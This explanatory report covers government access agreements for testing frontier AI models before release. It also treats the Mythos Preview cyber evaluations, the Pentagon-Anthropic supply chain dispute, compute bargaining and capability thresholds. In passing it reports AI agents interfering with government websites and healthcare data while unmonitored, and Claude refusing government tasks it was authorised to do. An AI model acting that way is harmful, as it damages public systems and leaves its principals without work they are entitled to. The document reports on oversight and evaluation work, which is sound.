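# Agreements that give governments access to frontier AI models because of specific dangerous capabilities

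## What these agreements are and how they began

An access agreement lets a government test or use a developer's artificial intelligence (AI) model on stated terms. Most such agreements concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They usually include pre-deployment access, which is access before the model's public release. The United States government signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by May 2026 it had agreements with five companies. These cover whatever major model a company builds next. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a model from the public because of its skill at hacking. Since then governments have also bargained over particular abilities, negotiating who may have a model that can break into computer networks, how early they may have it, and under what conditions.

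### Frontier models, testing and consent

When the White House obtained the first testing promises from companies in 2023, it defined the models covered as those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, highlighted this clarification in its commentary. A model that qualifies under this definition one year can be ordinary the next, so an agreement that listed its models by name would soon be out of date.

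To test a model before release, evaluators give it tasks in a field such as hacking or biology, record how many it completes, and compare the result with those of earlier models. The public version has safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) that stop it from helping with dangerous tasks. When the model refuses a task, testers learn that the safeguards worked that time, but little about what the model could do for someone who got around them. Governments therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with some or all of those protections removed.

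Only the developer can supply a copy of an unreleased model, which is a very large file of numbers (its weights) on computers the developer controls. A government can subscribe to a public model like any other customer, but for an unreleased one it needs either the developer's consent or a law that compels access. American law has not compelled access, so American officials need the developer's consent. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to submit the results of their own safety tests. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) first said that the government ran the tests itself under that order, but was later corrected. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and in October 2026 AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reported that his administration had ended the requirement to share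 test results.

### The bodies that do the testing

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes the request. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that has measured AI models' hacking skill since 2023.

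Other American agencies join CAISI's work through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024 as the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Department of Energy, including ten national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce exists because CAISI has the relationship with the companies, while other parts of the government have much of the expertise on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

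CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of UK AISI, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published in November 2026. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By 12 October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change followed a late September executive order that directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Anyone looking for the body's documents has to search under all three names.

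### From promises to agreements, 2023 to 2026

The first step came on 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) committed to internal and external security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) named biosecurity and cybersecurity among the most significant risks. The companies also promised to share information with governments about managing risk, but the commitments gave no government agency a testing role or a right to examine models.

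Until the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, only the developers had tested new models for safety, as Rishi Sunak complained in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). At a session of the summit, ten countries, the European Union and a group of developers endorsed the principle of external evaluation, before and after deployment, for dangers to national security and public safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, gives the leading role to the governments of countries where developers build the models. It adds that other governments remain responsible for protecting their own citizens, and that the testing governments will plan to share results with them where it is safe. Britain launched its institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, the same day, aiming to have tests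 ready for the models due in 2024.

The first American agreements followed on 29 August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that such memoranda are not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute was to get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and the parties were to research together how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Later that year, a presidential memorandum on national security made some of this work an official task. According to NIST slides, the presidential memorandum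 directed the institute to test at least two frontier models and to coordinate with other agencies on classified testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

The change of administration in 2025 changed how the government described this work more than the work itself. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the body's new name, CAISI, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security for too long. Yet the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept voluntary agreements with developers central to the body's job. It gave CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations and directed it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department also added a task with a different purpose, assessing foreign AI systems and the state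 of international competition, and a developer that hands over a model now contributes to both this task and the risk evaluations.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* sets out the main provisions:

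- CAISI may evaluate models before they are publicly available, and may go on assessing them after release.
- Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can examine capabilities relevant to national security.
- Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the unclassified role that Commerce had described a year earlier.

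By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that no company had released. NIST did not break the figure down by developer or field, so it is evidence that CAISI tests models routinely but gives little information about what the tests found. The stated benefits are shared information, "voluntary product improvements" and government understanding of what the models can do. The announcement does not give CAISI the power to delay a release or attach conditions to it.

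Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* on 24 June that the White House was still pressing Meta, one of the seven companies of 2023, to submit its models for review. Seven weeks earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* had overlooked Meta when it concluded that every major American frontier developer was taking part.

The government's side of these agreements has been unsteady. In May 2026 CAISI had no permanent legal standing, because Congress had passed none of the bills that would provide it. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the post of director after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November AP found that the centre had no permanent director and was no longer publishing its research. Members of Congress had asked for an explanation of the halt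 in publishing in August. Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information, a news website, of a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The centre's relationship with the White House matters to developers because it determines who will see their test results.

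### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, four weeks before the May agreements, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected technology companies instead of releasing it generally. MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models* summarised the reason as the model's ability to find weaknesses in software and potentially exploit them. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* said the announcement felt like a marketing campaign, a suspicion that companies invite when they call their own products too dangerous to sell. This made an outside measurement valuable. UK AISI could provide one because it had early access, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* recounts, and because it had results from earlier models for comparison.

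UK AISI used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must find and exploit a flaw in a target system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. These exercises measure single skills, whereas a real intrusion requires dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute had also built a simulated attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus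 4.6, also made by Anthropic.

The institute cautioned that its simulated network had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies commonly run, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers had also directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. The result supports the claim that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended systems by itself once somebody has given it access, but it doesn't show how the model would fare against a well-defended system. The sample was also small, and three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

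In May the AI Security Institute reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also finished a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. An agreement that requires only a single test before release may miss such gains, because a model can improve without a new name or launch. GPT-5.5's result also showed that the ability was not limited to the one company that had chosen to hold its model back. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) had argued in early May that other developers would soon have similar models and might be less cautious.

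Officials in Washington reacted quickly. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, held two meetings with technology firms and trade groups about the risks. It was also discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models for federal, state and local government. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an executive order under which models that might create vulnerabilities would be released to the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The same administration had spent its first year removing rules on AI. Officials also wanted to use the model themselves. The NSA was already using it to look for weaknesses in government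 software, and the White House was considering ways for other agencies to get round a ban on Anthropic's products.

How much of the turn was due to Mythos is less certain than the headlines implied. One of the two people who described the Pentagon framework to Axios said that work on it had begun before the model appeared. Tom's Hardware noted that the New York Times had treated Mythos as the catalyst without quoting anyone who confirmed it. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans* also called Mythos the trigger, but it cited growing public concern in both parties and the departure of David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, as further causes. Hassett came closest to officially confirming Mythos's role when he tied the proposed order to models that create vulnerabilities. Mythos most likely sped up a change already under way and focused it on hacking.

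### General and capability-specific agreements

The agreements of 2024 and May 2026 are general. They let CAISI test a company's major new models, whatever those models can do. Under a capability-specific agreement, extra access or conditions on release begin when a model can do a particular thing. The point at which they begin is called a capability threshold. Executive Order 14409, for example, uses the term "covered frontier model" for one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

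General and capability-specific agreements cover different models. If a developer finishes a model that writes and translates much better than its last one but is no better at hacking, the government may test it under a general agreement but not under a cyber-specific one. If an existing model instead improves sharply at hacking through an update, as Mythos Preview appears to have done, a general agreement that mentions only new models might not cover it. A capability-specific agreement would, provided that someone had measured the improvement. Without the routine access that a general agreement gives, a government must rely on the developer to report that a model has crossed the capability threshold.

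Hacking was the first ability to be treated this way, although it was not the first that officials worried about. The promises of 2023 and CAISI's 2025 instructions both covered biosecurity as well as cybersecurity. Biosecurity entered government testing through the national security memorandum and the weapons expertise of the TRAINS agencies. No single model prompted that testing in the way Mythos did for hacking. Autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks with little or no human direction, was not among the three examples of risk that Commerce gave in 2025. It came to officials' attention through accidents. In October 2026, AP described months of debate about AI agents that had interfered with US government websites and healthcare data while nobody was checking them.

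## What each side can bargain with: security, contracts and compute

No American law requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model. A company that hands one over expects something in return or fears what may follow a refusal. Companies seldom explain which, so most accounts of their motives are inference. One clear motive is to get outside evidence about their own products, which UK AISI's tests provided for Claude Mythos Preview. Another is that cooperation may keep the system voluntary. In May 2026 the White House was openly considering a compulsory one.

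In the end the White House kept the system voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites the developer of a covered frontier model to give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for clients of the law firm Skadden, says the framework could still become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. A developer that expects this has a reason to join early, while the details are still undecided.

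The hope of government contracts can't fully explain why AI companies give the government access to their models. Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI in the spring of 2026, while the Pentagon was trying to drive the company out of military work. Tom's Hardware noted that the agreement coexisted with this separate dispute. OpenAI, which does have Pentagon contracts, also supports federal testing of advanced models, possibly by CAISI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

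### The security case for early access

Governments hold, and keep classified, much of what is known about which real networks a foreign intelligence service is probing and what kept a past weapons programme from succeeding. A developer usually can't get this information, though it can find out for itself whether its model breaks into a test network. Testers who have the information can concentrate on the steps that real attackers find hard, so their results are better evidence of danger than a score on public exercises.

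The same reasoning applies to biology. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are spreading abilities that only state-sponsored programmes used to have. If so, the people best placed to judge a model's answers are those who have studied such programmes, many of whom work for governments.

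The other half of the argument is timing, because a model that finds software flaws helps whoever gets it first. If officials learn of a new ability on release day, attackers and defenders start together, and defenders are slower because they have to repair every flaw while an attacker needs only one. Executive Order 14409 is designed to give defenders a head start. As Levi and colleagues describe it, the order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm discoveries and decide which repairs come first. The order also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency, to widen access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Unlike a developer, CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems.

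The case for early access is strongest for hacking, because fixing software can take days or weeks. A new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks takes much longer, so 30 days' notice of a biological capability would mainly help a government press for stronger safeguards. The argument supports letting a government see a model early and prepare, but doesn't by itself support letting officials decide when the model is released or letting the armed forces use it as they like.

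### Secrecy, favouritism and what security testing omits

Critics object first to the secrecy. Under the June order, the director of the NSA uses classified benchmarks to decide which models count as covered frontier models. Outside researchers cannot check these decisions, and the public cannot tell how hard the tests are. Defenders of secrecy can reply that publishing a benchmark would show attackers which abilities to look for and let developers train their models to the test. These are good reasons to hide the questions but weaker reasons to hide the results, since UK AISI published Mythos Preview's success rates without publishing instructions for its attacks. CAISI, by contrast, had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

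Developers also worry about favouritism. The same administration helps choose the trusted partners that receive a restricted model, awards contracts and picks the head of the testing body. Collin Burns lost the directorship of CAISI because of White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Tom's Hardware. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. A tester's findings should not depend on which company the president likes, even though a government has to choose its suppliers and vet the people who handle secrets. Keeping the tester and the buyer in separate departments gives some protection, but less if the testers begin reporting to the White House.

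A bargain about national security also leaves out harms that security agencies don't handle. The June order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gives reckless medical advice, or that encourages a user in a mental health crisis, could fall well below it. Other authorities may deal with such harms. California's attorney general, for example, sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November 2026, and the company called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast. But a lawsuit usually follows a product's release, so it is a poor substitute for testing beforehand. Commentators also disagree about the order's voluntary basis, according to Levi and colleagues, with some fearing that it will lead to stricter regulation and others thinking a voluntary system too weak for the threat.

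### Expertise, programmes and contracts

Classified expertise is the only thing the government offers that the testing agreements themselves tie to access. Developers receive it through evaluators' feedback, which is more useful the more officials are allowed to disclose. A company that is told only that its model passed a threshold learns much less than one that is told which tasks the model completed and where its safeguards failed. To receive more detailed feedback, the company needs staff with security clearances, which Levi and colleagues advise developers to obtain or maintain.

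Developers can also benefit from taking part in government programmes. Under the June order, covered frontier models may go to federal agencies, state and local authorities and the operators of critical infrastructure, so the programme is a route to customers as well as a security measure. The order contains no penalty for a developer that stays out, but Levi and colleagues, who are lawyers, predict that such a company may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner.

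Contracts are the oldest of these instruments, and the Trump administration has already used them to influence how models behave. In July 2025 the president ordered agencies to buy language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", according to Cooper, Klapper and colleagues in *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*. That condition applied to the models' answers, not to whether the government could test them. The largest attempt to use contracts as pressure came seven months later and concerned what the armed forces could do with a model they had already bought.

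### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that prohibited the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and refused to let a supplier decide which operations were acceptable. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that on 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk.

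The label lets the department exclude a supplier whose products it considers a security danger, and governments had previously used it only for companies linked to foreign adversaries. It was much more threatening than losing one contract because Hegseth required every military contractor, supplier and partner to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. A company that built aircraft parts might have had to stop using Claude in its offices. Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing the result.

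He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation under the first statute on 26 March and issued a final ruling against it on 27 August, when Anthropic won four of its five claims. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but she found that officials had set out to punish the company for criticising the government in public. She also rejected the government's technical argument that Anthropic might keep hidden access to a model after installing it in a national security system, finding that it had no such access. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her view that Claude was "no riskier to the national security than any other 'black box'" model.

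On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, but thought them irrelevant because the statute concerns what a supplier does, not its motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the central finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary.

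By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough to uphold the designation that the company had trained the model and could in theory send out updates. The judges also cited times Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. They said they did not disagree with the California ruling, yet they rejected free speech and due process arguments much like those Lin had accepted.

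Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and sends out updates, so on the majority's reasoning the department could apply the label to almost any of them once it disagreed with a refusal. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, made a similar point to the court on 20 October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also argued that the department had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. The Pentagon does have a legitimate concern, because an army that depends on a tool needs to know that it will work in the middle of an operation, and people could die if the supplier later changes its mind. A contract could address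 that risk, for instance by fixing the version in use and requiring notice of any change, without a label that also drives away the supplier's other customers.

Under the ruling, the Pentagon could still remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It mainly argued that the judges had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors until it could cover any government contractor, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on Reuters and Al Jazeera.

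On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision had appeared by 3 December 2026.

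Nine months of pressure did not change Anthropic's terms. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk because of its terms of service. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic says the talks failed over two narrower uses, so the parties disagree even about what the company refused.

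Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions of dollars, though no court has assessed that figure. It could bear them, but a smaller developer might well have given way. The day before Michael spoke, Anthropic had begun trading on the Nasdaq after raising $81.3 billion from investors, about four hundred times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract.

OpenAI reached a different result with similar limits. It says its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted those terms, so the limits alone cannot fully explain the treatment of Anthropic. Part of the explanation may be who makes the final decisions about military use. OpenAI's statement of principles says the role of companies is to help inform those decisions, "not make them alone".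 Lin's findings suggest that Anthropic's public arguments with the government were another factor.

The dispute was always about how the Pentagon could use Claude. The Pentagon did not demand to test the model before release, and CAISI kept dealing with Anthropic under its own agreement. One part of government can therefore work with a developer on testing while another finds it unacceptable as a supplier. But the appeals court counted a model's past refusals against its developer, so a developer that lets officials examine its safeguards has reason to ask which other departments will read the results.

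### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

Days before he announced the designation, Hegseth had proposed invoking the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. The 1950 law lets the president require private companies to put national defence orders first. Lin treated the proposal as evidence against him. She reasoned that the government would hardly want to compel a company to supply an essential product if it believed the company was a saboteur.

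President Biden's 2023 order had already used the act to require frontier AI developers to report their safety tests. Forcing a company to deliver a model, or to retrain one so that it no longer refuses certain tasks, would be a much heavier demand than reporting. Since Hegseth did not carry out the proposal, neither court had to decide whether the act allows it. The act has also drawn interest outside the Pentagon, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devote an appendix of their report on biological threats to it.

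For testing, a government would probably get less by compelling a company than it gets with the company's consent. An order could secure a copy of a model, but it would be harder to compel help from the engineers who know how to get the best performance out of it, or early warning that a model still in training has begun to show a dangerous skill. In a negotiation, the act may be most useful as a threat, which weakens somewhat each time an official makes it and doesn't follow through.

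### Compute

Developers need compute, meaning chips, data centres and electrical power, more than they need any single customer. Governments own land where data centres could be built, issue the building permits and license exports of advanced chips. They could trade some of this for access to models, but documented examples are rare, and the clearest is an American executive order that lasted six months.

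President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, in his last week in office. It told the Departments of Defense and Energy to look for at least three sites each on their own land, where private companies could build data centres able to train frontier models. The companies would pay for everything. In the lease they would also accept conditions on the models, which the White House's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) sets out:

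- The owner or operator of the data centre would sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. It would cover research and evaluations on models that anyone developed, ran or stored at the site, so as to assess national security and other significant risks.
- It would work with the government on regularly recurring assessments of what the models developed there meant for national security.
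- Where appropriate, it would commit to supplying those models for national security uses, on terms no worse than market rates.
- It would follow government standards for protecting the site, including the model weights.

Under the first condition, developers sign an access agreement in exchange for land. Under the third, they supply models for the government's own purposes, which is close to what the Pentagon later wanted from Anthropic. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), combined the two aims. A developer that signed would have had its models evaluated both for risks and for their potential to advance national security objectives.

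The order had gaps as a means of testing models. The memorandum was to "facilitate" evaluations, but the order did not require anyone to provide a model before its release, or set a capability threshold that would trigger such a requirement. The two departments could leave out any term they thought inconsistent with national defence or the public interest. The order also placed the duty on whoever owned or operated the data centre, and allowed the owner, the operator and the companies working there to be different. A cloud provider could therefore have signed in good faith and still had no right to hand over a customer's model. A later order would need to bind the developer as well as the data centre's owner or operator.

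President Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025, about three weeks after the departments were due to announce the winning bids. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) cited its "pages of DEI and climate requirements", meaning conditions on diversity and clean energy, as the reason. The revocation also ended the testing terms. The replacement, Executive Order 14318, offers developers more, with fewer conditions. Under the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, or whose sponsors commit at least $500 million, can qualify for loans, grants, tax incentives and faster environmental reviews, and the government may lease them federal land. The order has no terms on testing models or access to them.

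Under the new order, the Commerce Department runs the financial support, and the Interior and Energy departments must consult it about which project sponsors get permission to build on their land. Commerce is also the parent of CAISI, so an official who wanted to favour cooperative companies would have the means to do it. This is an inference from the department's two roles, and nothing in the order connects them.

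Since then, the government has mostly asked builders for electricity. In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine bases to data centre companies. Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, reports that the companies must generate their own power and be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* helps explain this priority. It estimated energy costs for 31 candidate sites and found that nearly all of them lacked the generating capacity for a one-gigawatt data centre. At that size, energy infrastructure costs about as much as the data centre itself. The report's recommendations cover energy, household electricity bills, security responsibilities and the eventual dismantling of the sites.

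If power is the scarce input, land alone gives a government little influence. A quick permit for a power plant or a grid connection would give it more. Also, the companies asking for land often don't build models. The Center for Western Priorities, which tracks federal land records, found 35 pending applications for data centres and related infrastructure on American public land, according to TechRadar's *The US wants to fill thousands of acres of public land*. One developer, Copia, had submitted 16 proposals. Requiring model testing in those leases would run into the same problem as Biden's order, because the company signing the lease would control the building but not the model.

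Governments could also bargain with export licences. A government that licenses the sale of advanced chips abroad can refuse a licence or attach conditions, such as guards and inspections at the foreign data centre. It could in principle also require that models trained there be open to testing. That condition would affect developers with large plans overseas but have little effect on one that trains all its models at home. The link between export licences and model access is an inference, and a licence that protects chips from theft should not count as a testing agreement. Governments can also help developers sell abroad. One of the July 2025 orders promotes exports of complete American AI packages, according to Cooper and colleagues. A developer hoping for that help has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, but this does not give the government a right to examine its models, so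 export help should not count as a testing agreement either. Export controls can also apply to the models themselves, as they did to Anthropic's in June 2026.

A state that owns computing facilities could offer time on a national supercomputer in return for being allowed to test whatever the user trains there. The offer would appeal most to universities and small companies, whose models are the least likely to be at the frontier. A company that can raise tens of billions of dollars has less need of it, unless chips or power become so scarce that the company can't buy them quickly. Biden's order did not try this approach, since it left the data centres in private hands. Britain has itself been given compute and model credits.

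Compute is thus a strong bargaining tool in theory, but the American government has mostly given it away without asking for access to models in return. This may be because officials want data centres built at home before China builds its own, and are reluctant to add a condition that might send a project elsewhere.

### What developers hold

A developer's main strength is that nobody else can supply its unreleased model. The Pentagon's threat to stop buying Claude was credible because it could use a rival's product for many tasks, but an agency that wants to know what a particular unreleased model can do has no substitute. Developers are therefore in a stronger position over testing than over sales, as long as no law compels them to allow testing.

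Mythos Preview showed how much an unusual capability can improve that position. In May 2026, two months after the Pentagon had formally labelled Anthropic a risk, Michael described Mythos to CNBC as "a separate national security moment" because of its skill at finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Lin noted that the government was still discussing working with the company on the model for sensitive purposes. The 17 former officials cited the same interest when they warned of the possible consequences of excluding Anthropic. The advantage is temporary, and a developer with a lead in one field has to use it before rivals catch up. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first results within about a month.

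The government has few people skilled at testing models. A good test requires someone who can find the prompts and tools that get the best performance from a model, and the developer's staff have usually had months of practice. CAISI, with its small budget, must either hire such people from the companies or depend on the companies' help. Hiring them creates conflicts of interest, or at least the suspicion of them, as Burns found. Depending on the companies lets a developer influence how capable its model appears. An access agreement can reduce the problem by requiring the company to share its best results and the methods behind them.

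When a model runs on the developer's servers, the company can in principle record every question the testers ask. This hardly matters for a public exercise, but questions about a particular pathogen or control system could reveal what an intelligence agency knows or fears. Moving the model to a classified government network keeps the questions private, but the company must then trust the state to protect the weights, its most valuable property.

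Developers can also choose which governments to approach first. Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to Mythos Preview, and the institute's published results shaped public understanding of the model. OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. A company that several governments want to work with can compare their terms. A government that publishes carefully and protects what it receives may get a model sooner than one that has more to offer but behaves unpredictably. American companies have less freedom to choose than the list of partners implies, because the US government can restrict which foreigners may use their models.

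## Deciding which capability brings a model under an agreement

A government and a developer need a rule for deciding whether their agreement covers a model before they can bargain over it. By 2026 governments and companies were using four kinds of rule. A government can test the model, measure the computing power used to train it, rely on thresholds the developer has set for itself, or list risks that every developer must examine. These rules can give opposite answers about the same model, so negotiators who agree on a rule are also deciding much of what the government will see.

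### A classified government test

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses a government test of cyber capabilities to decide which models it covers, so skill in biology can't bring a model under the order. Section 3 gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for those capabilities. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

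Section 3(a) leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, among others. The wording leaves unclear whether the director decides the threshold, which models cross it, or both. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, interprets it as giving the director the final say on individual models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as covering both decisions, and objects that no outsider has the standing or expertise to catch the director's mistakes. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consultative role, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects CAISI to contribute because much of the government's testing expertise is there.

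Under section 3(b)(i) of the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would count as covered. The answer applies only to that model, and the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate". A company planning its next model has no published score to compare with its own results, and Hickok points out that staff without security clearances may never learn where the threshold is.

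In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the resulting model. She accepts that some of the testing has to stay secret. She cites export control as a precedent, because the government has for decades published clear thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, while classifying its assessment methods. For AI, the government would publish which hacking abilities lead to designation, what evidence the director needs, and how the director decides.

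The government chose to publish much less. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was complete, but it had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It also would not say who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The document was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

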